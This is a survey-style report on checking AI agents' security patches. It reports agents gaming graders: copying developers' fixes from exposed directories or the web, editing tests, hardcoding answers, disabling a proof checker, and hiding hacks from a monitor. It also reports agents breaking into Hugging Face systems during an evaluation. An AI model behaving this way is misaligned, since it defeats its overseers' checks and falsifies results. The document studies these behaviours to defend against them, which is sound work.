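Le and colleagues recreated an early version of their test setup to see what a careless file layout would do. The agent ran as root and could read and write a directory that held its build instructions, the developers' fix and the developers' tests, so it could have rewritten the tests. Given a crash in PHP's debugger, the agent spent its first six tool calls in that directory and then made the same edits as the developers, character for character.

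In another run, on the Go library xz, the agent fetched the official fix from the web. Switching off its search tool would not have been enough, because an agent with a command line can download the same page with an ordinary program such as `curl`. Le and colleagues now take these precautions:

- They delete the project's version history and start a new one that contains only the vulnerable version.
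- The agent runs without root privileges, and its container holds only the files it is meant to see.
- The developers' fix and tests stay in a separate container that only the grader uses.
- Before adding the developers' tests, the grader restores every file that those tests change.

They introduced the last step to prevent clashes with the agents' own tests, but it also undoes any tampering there.

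The company Reflection took similar measures when it trained Beam, an open-weight model for coding and other agent work. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the grader applies each submitted patch in a separate environment, so the agent's other changes to its own environment can't affect the result. Reflection had first let the agent and the grader share an environment for some command-line tasks, but that setup generally failed to resist reward hacking.

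A patch can still carry an attack into a separate environment, for example by changing the compiler options to remove the sanitizer. The grader should therefore use its own build settings and reject changes to the files that control testing. For one set of tasks, Reflection rejected patches that altered which tests run or how Python loads its modules. Ordinary source code can also switch off part of a sanitizer, as the AddressSanitizer example showed. A grader could detect this by adding a memory error to the patched build and checking that the sanitizer reports it.

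Network access is harder to remove, because many projects download packages when they build. The Qwen Team, in *The Verification Horizon*, cut off the network only for tasks that didn't need it. Reflection can redirect package requests to internal copies or fixed snapshots, and it logs the traffic from each environment. The date of the snapshot matters for security work, because an agent repairing plexus-utils could download the fixed release from an up-to-date package server.

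### What to ask of a judging model

Many developers also use a judging model, a language model that reads a patch or a test and gives a verdict on it. Rajan ran the code to check how often these verdicts were right.

In the experiment, one model tried to repair weak graders by writing new tests to catch each wrong patch that had passed a task's tests. A useful test must pass on the reference patch and fail on the wrong one. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed on it, so a grader that included them would reject correct fixes. Some imported a module from the wrong place, and at least one checked for the opposite of the documented behaviour.

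Rajan discarded the tests that failed on the reference patch, then used a judging model to predict whether each remaining test would catch its wrong patch. Over three runs, 42 of the positive verdicts could be checked by running the tests, and 16 of those were wrong because the tests passed on both patches. In a run that kept the tests that failed on the reference patch, the judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as fully repaired, but only one was.

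Eight tasks are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the judge's mistakes were easy to find because it was predicting what a program would do, and running the program showed whether it was right. Running the code also exposed two faults in Rajan's scripts that had raised no error. In one, the model had been writing tests against the wrong patches because a later run had overwritten the file that listed the patches. Rajan concludes that verdicts should come from running the code wherever possible. A similar pipeline that followed this rule produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan eventually confirmed in SWE-smith's training data.

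Execution can't decide everything. Across all the runs, 31 of the judge's 92 positive verdicts were uncheckable, mostly because a test would not fit into the project or crashed on the reference patch. Rajan recommends treating a check that doesn't run as a failure. A deeper problem arises when two programs both run but give different answers, because execution doesn't show which answer is right or whether the difference matters. Among the 169 SWE-smith patches that differed from the reference on an input from the bug report, a reviewing model judged 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Execution also can't show that a patch blocks an attack nobody has thought of.

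A judge is useful for such questions, but they are also the hardest for it to answer correctly. The Qwen Team tested a judge against human labels on two of them. It did well at deciding whether a task's instructions were clear (F1 of 0.91) and less well at deciding whether the tests matched them (0.81), even with the reference patch.

Developers can limit the damage from bad verdicts by restricting what a judge can do. Rajan's reviewing model could dismiss a difference that execution had found, but it could not flag a patch for which execution had found none. Beam's judge examines only submissions that have passed the tests, and it can only take the reward away. Reflection can also set the system to fail a submission if the judge doesn't respond. In the small model of training, a judge that can only take rewards away helps only if it rejects a larger share of overfitted fixes than of correct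 ones.

The information given to the judge also matters. *EviRepair* (2026) describes a repair system in which a reviewing model receives the patch and a table of test cases with their expected and actual results, but not the reasoning of the model that wrote the patch. A persuasive but mistaken explanation therefore can't influence the review. The reviewer can still make the same mistake independently. If both models treat `startsWith` as a directory comparison, the reviewer will approve the 2016 check.

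### Monitoring how the model produced a patch

The Qwen Team built a monitor to catch copied fixes and similar shortcuts. It reads the full log of each training run, including commands, network requests, version-history searches and the files the agent opened or edited. It looks for a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request or searching for a commit's identifier. When it finds one, the training process penalizes the text the model generated in that attempt.

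After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of attempts, mainly those that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any new recurring shortcut to the list. The team used three sets of ordinary bug reports to compare models trained with and without the monitor. They counted a pass as hacked if it triggered the monitor and clean otherwise.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor (%) | Clean passes, monitor (%) | Hacked passes, no monitor (%) | Hacked passes, monitor (%) |
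|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 | 64.98 | 41.35 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 | 66.33 | 23.76 | 0.84 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 | 50.27 | 20.61 | 0.13 |
| Average | 40.22 | 60.53 | 28.57 | 0.56 |

With the monitor, the model solved about 50% more tasks without a detected shortcut. But the ordinary test score, which counts both clean and hacked passes, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone who looked only at that score would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

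The 0.56% figure is probably too low, because training penalised shortcuts using the same kind of monitoring that produced the figure. A shortcut missing from the list would escape the penalty and then count as a clean pass. More generally, penalising only the hacks a monitor detects may teach a model to hide its hacks rather than stop hacking.

Monitoring also can't detect honest mistakes. If a model reads the plexus-utils source, reasons about it and writes the 2016 check, its log will show nothing suspicious.

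### Letting the model report a problem

Models sometimes cheat because the task is broken and an honest solution would fail. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether models would report the fault if they had a way to do so. Eight models from five companies attempted nine programming-contest problems from EvilGenie with faulty tests, which reject valid answers or contain wrong ones. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 attempts per condition.

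The conditions combined two additions to the agent's workspace: a tool for sending a report about the task to an independent authority, and a written policy that forbids hardcoding answers and editing test files. An attempt counted as hacking if the agent hardcoded answers or edited test files.

| | No policy | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

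With both additions, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and only the two Gemini models continued. The share of problems solved hardly changed (50.6% with neither addition and 52.5% with both). In a separate test by Gomez, a one-line instruction against cheating lowered hacking only to 16.9%.

Agents could always have mentioned the fault in their final answer, but they rarely did. In 1,800 attempts, they raised a concern about the tests 797 times in their reasoning or code comments, but only 213 times in their submitted answers. Of the 154 reports they made with the tool, 153 named the real fault.

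Agents had the reporting tool only on faulty problems, so that accuracy doesn't show how often they would send false reports about sound tasks. The tool's description also told agents that reporting is always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from that of the instruction. In over a third of the attempts counted as hacking across the four conditions, the agent edited a test file but submitted a correct solution.

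The equivalent for a security patch would be a field for known gaps. The model that wrote the 2016 check while aware of the sibling directory could note in that field that `../target_EVIL/f` still gets through. A maintainer could then finish the fix, and the grader could add that entry to its tests for other attempts.

But the incentives are different. The faulty tests in Gomez's experiment blocked honest solutions, so a report gave the agent a way out. A partial patch that blocks the PoC has already passed, and the model gains nothing by admitting the gap. In training, a developer would have to pay for the admission. Suppose a complete fix earns 1 and a partial fix with an honest report earns *r*. A partial fix without a report earns 1 unless the grader catches it, which happens with probability *d*. Silence then earns 1 − *d* on average, so honesty pays only if

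*r* > 1 − *d*

Under plain exploit replay, *d*, the chance of catching a partial fix, is zero for any patch that blocks the PoC. To encourage a model to admit a gap, the reward for doing so would have to exceed the reward for a complete fix, and the model would then do best by leaving gaps on purpose. If stronger tests catch 60% of partial fixes, a reward of 0.5 is enough to favour honesty, while a complete fix still earns a higher reward. A reporting field in training therefore depends on better tests and can't replace them. To discourage invented gaps, the grader could reward only reports that include an exploit, and run each exploit against the patch.

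OpenAI has proposed something similar for broken tasks. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation that contained impossible tasks. According to Gomez, OpenAI said in its review that the lack of a "safe exit" from difficult tasks contributed to the incident, and suggested rewarding agents that identify a broken task and stop.

### Proving that a condition holds for every input

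All the methods so far sample inputs or opinions, so their results remain "a testing claim", as Iranmanesh and colleagues say of their own. A proof instead starts from a precise condition, such as "this index is always less than the array's length", and shows by logic that no input can violate it.

One way to get the condition is to derive it from the crash. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Tests*, did this with a tool called ExtractFix. Their example comes from Coreutils, the standard command-line programs on Linux. The code fills `size` bytes with a repeating pattern by copying the bytes it has already written, and it doubles the length each time:

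`for (i = 3; i < size / 2; i *= 2) memcpy(r + i, r, i);`

`if (i < size) memcpy(r + i, r, size - i);`

In C, `memcpy` must not copy between overlapping regions. When `size` is 13, the loop ends with `i` equal to 6, and the last line copies 7 bytes to a place only 6 bytes further on. ExtractFix handles this in four steps:

1. It takes the general rule for the kind of crash from a template and fills in the program's variables. For the last line, the regions don't overlap if `size` ≤ 2 × `i`. Gao and colleagues call this the crash-free constraint.
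2. It traces which earlier statements affect the crash and picks a place for the fix, here the loop's condition.
3. It works backwards to find the least restrictive condition at that place that guarantees the constraint at the crash.
4. It searches for a small change to the code that makes the condition always true, and finds `i <= size / 2`.

With this change, the loop can end only when `i` is more than half of `size`, so the constraint holds whatever the size. An older test-driven tool, Fix2Fit, produced `i < size / 2 || i == 6`. That also stops the crash at size 13, but it leaves the original bug at 7, 25, 49 and so on. It also adds a bug for sizes 8 to 11, where the loop runs once too often and writes 12 bytes. Both patches pass exploit replay with the single input 13, but Fix2Fit's violates the constraint.

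The constraint doesn't cover everything that matters, though. Deleting the last line would satisfy it for every input but leave part of the buffer unfilled. ExtractFix reduces this risk by preferring small changes, but the proof covers only overlap, and only at one place in the code. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) says that a patch that satisfies the constraint is guaranteed to fix such vulnerabilities completely. That is true if the vulnerability is only the crash at that line. In mruby, the agent's check could satisfy a constraint at the line that crashed while other routines kept reading the same bad arguments.

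*Presentation* (2022) later extends the idea with SymDefFix, which searches for every path that leads to the error instead of relying on the path of one crash. The system in *Agent That Debugs* (2025) also uses the constraint, but translates it into plain language for a language model, which compares it with the program's actual state in a debugger. One reason for this design is that working backwards from the crash isn't always effective. The constraint helps the model look in the right place, but the resulting patch no longer comes with a proof.

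Scale is the usual obstacle. Hu and colleagues note that accurate models of real programs are hard to build and that the number of possible states can grow too large to check. AI agents have made much longer proofs feasible. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports proofs for parts of a widely used compression library. The proof for its largest function runs to 183,268 lines, and the project took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. A small, trusted program checks the proofs, so nobody needs to read them, but people approve every change to the conditions that the agents prove.

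That division of labour makes sense because an agent that can change the condition can weaken it until the proof succeeds, much as it could edit a test. Conditions written by models can also be wrong from the start. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes conditions for existing programs, tries to prove them, and revises those that fail. If the program is vulnerable, a revision may change the condition to allow the flaw.

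The archive extractor shows how easily this could happen. Someone might state the rule as "every file's full path begins with the full path of the chosen directory". The 2016 check enforces that rule for every possible entry name, so a proof would succeed even though an attacker could still write files to the sibling directory. The rule has to include the slash at the end of the directory's path, and whoever writes it has to understand why the slash is needed.

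A proof also depends on the link between the verified code and the code that runs. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which applies machine-checked proofs to real bug reports, assumes that its basic axioms are sound and that the program it verified behaves like the patch that was run. Its researchers tested both assumptions but did not prove them. A panel of language models checked the conditions, and the researchers call its verdicts "evidence rather than proof". The proof checker itself needs protection from tampering. In one of Rajan's audits, a model got a false pass on a mathematical task by switching off the part of the checker that validates proofs.

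### Human review

Human reviewers don't need a finished test or formal condition to ask what a patch should guarantee and whether the code guarantees it. The Qwen Team rate expert review as faithful and hard to game, but too slow for training. Reviewers in the AIxCC study needed about 45 minutes per patch. At that pace, one person would need more than 14 years to read all 40,960 attempts in one of Lu and colleagues' training runs.

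Human review also misses things. Rajan's attacks on SWE-bench Pro V2 succeeded even after its long repair. Reviewers can disagree, as the two raters of Sijwali and colleagues' repair sites did. And the 2016 check came from maintainers who knew what it was supposed to prevent.

Expert time is scarce, so it is best used on decisions that each affect many patches. Approving the condition a proof must establish takes minutes, much less time than reading the proof, and a corrected test applies to every later attempt. Reflection had experts check its judging models' verdicts on tasks, then used their findings to revise the questions it asked those models.

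An expert should still make the final decision on a patch that will go into a real program, using the results of the other checks. With a list of the attacks already tried, the reviewer can identify what those attacks have in common and look for an input that lacks it. For plexus-utils, the reviewer would look for paths that begin with `/tmp/x/target` but lie outside the directory.

When experts can review only a sample of the patches in a benchmark or training set, some of that sample should be drawn at random from the patches that passed every automated check. 1Password gave experts only the patches on which its two grading models disagreed, but with that approach nobody sees the errors that every check misses. If experts reject 40 of 100 randomly drawn passing patches, the true share of wrong patches probably lies between 30% and 50%. That is precise enough to show that a score is badly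 inflated, but not to rank two agents a few points apart.
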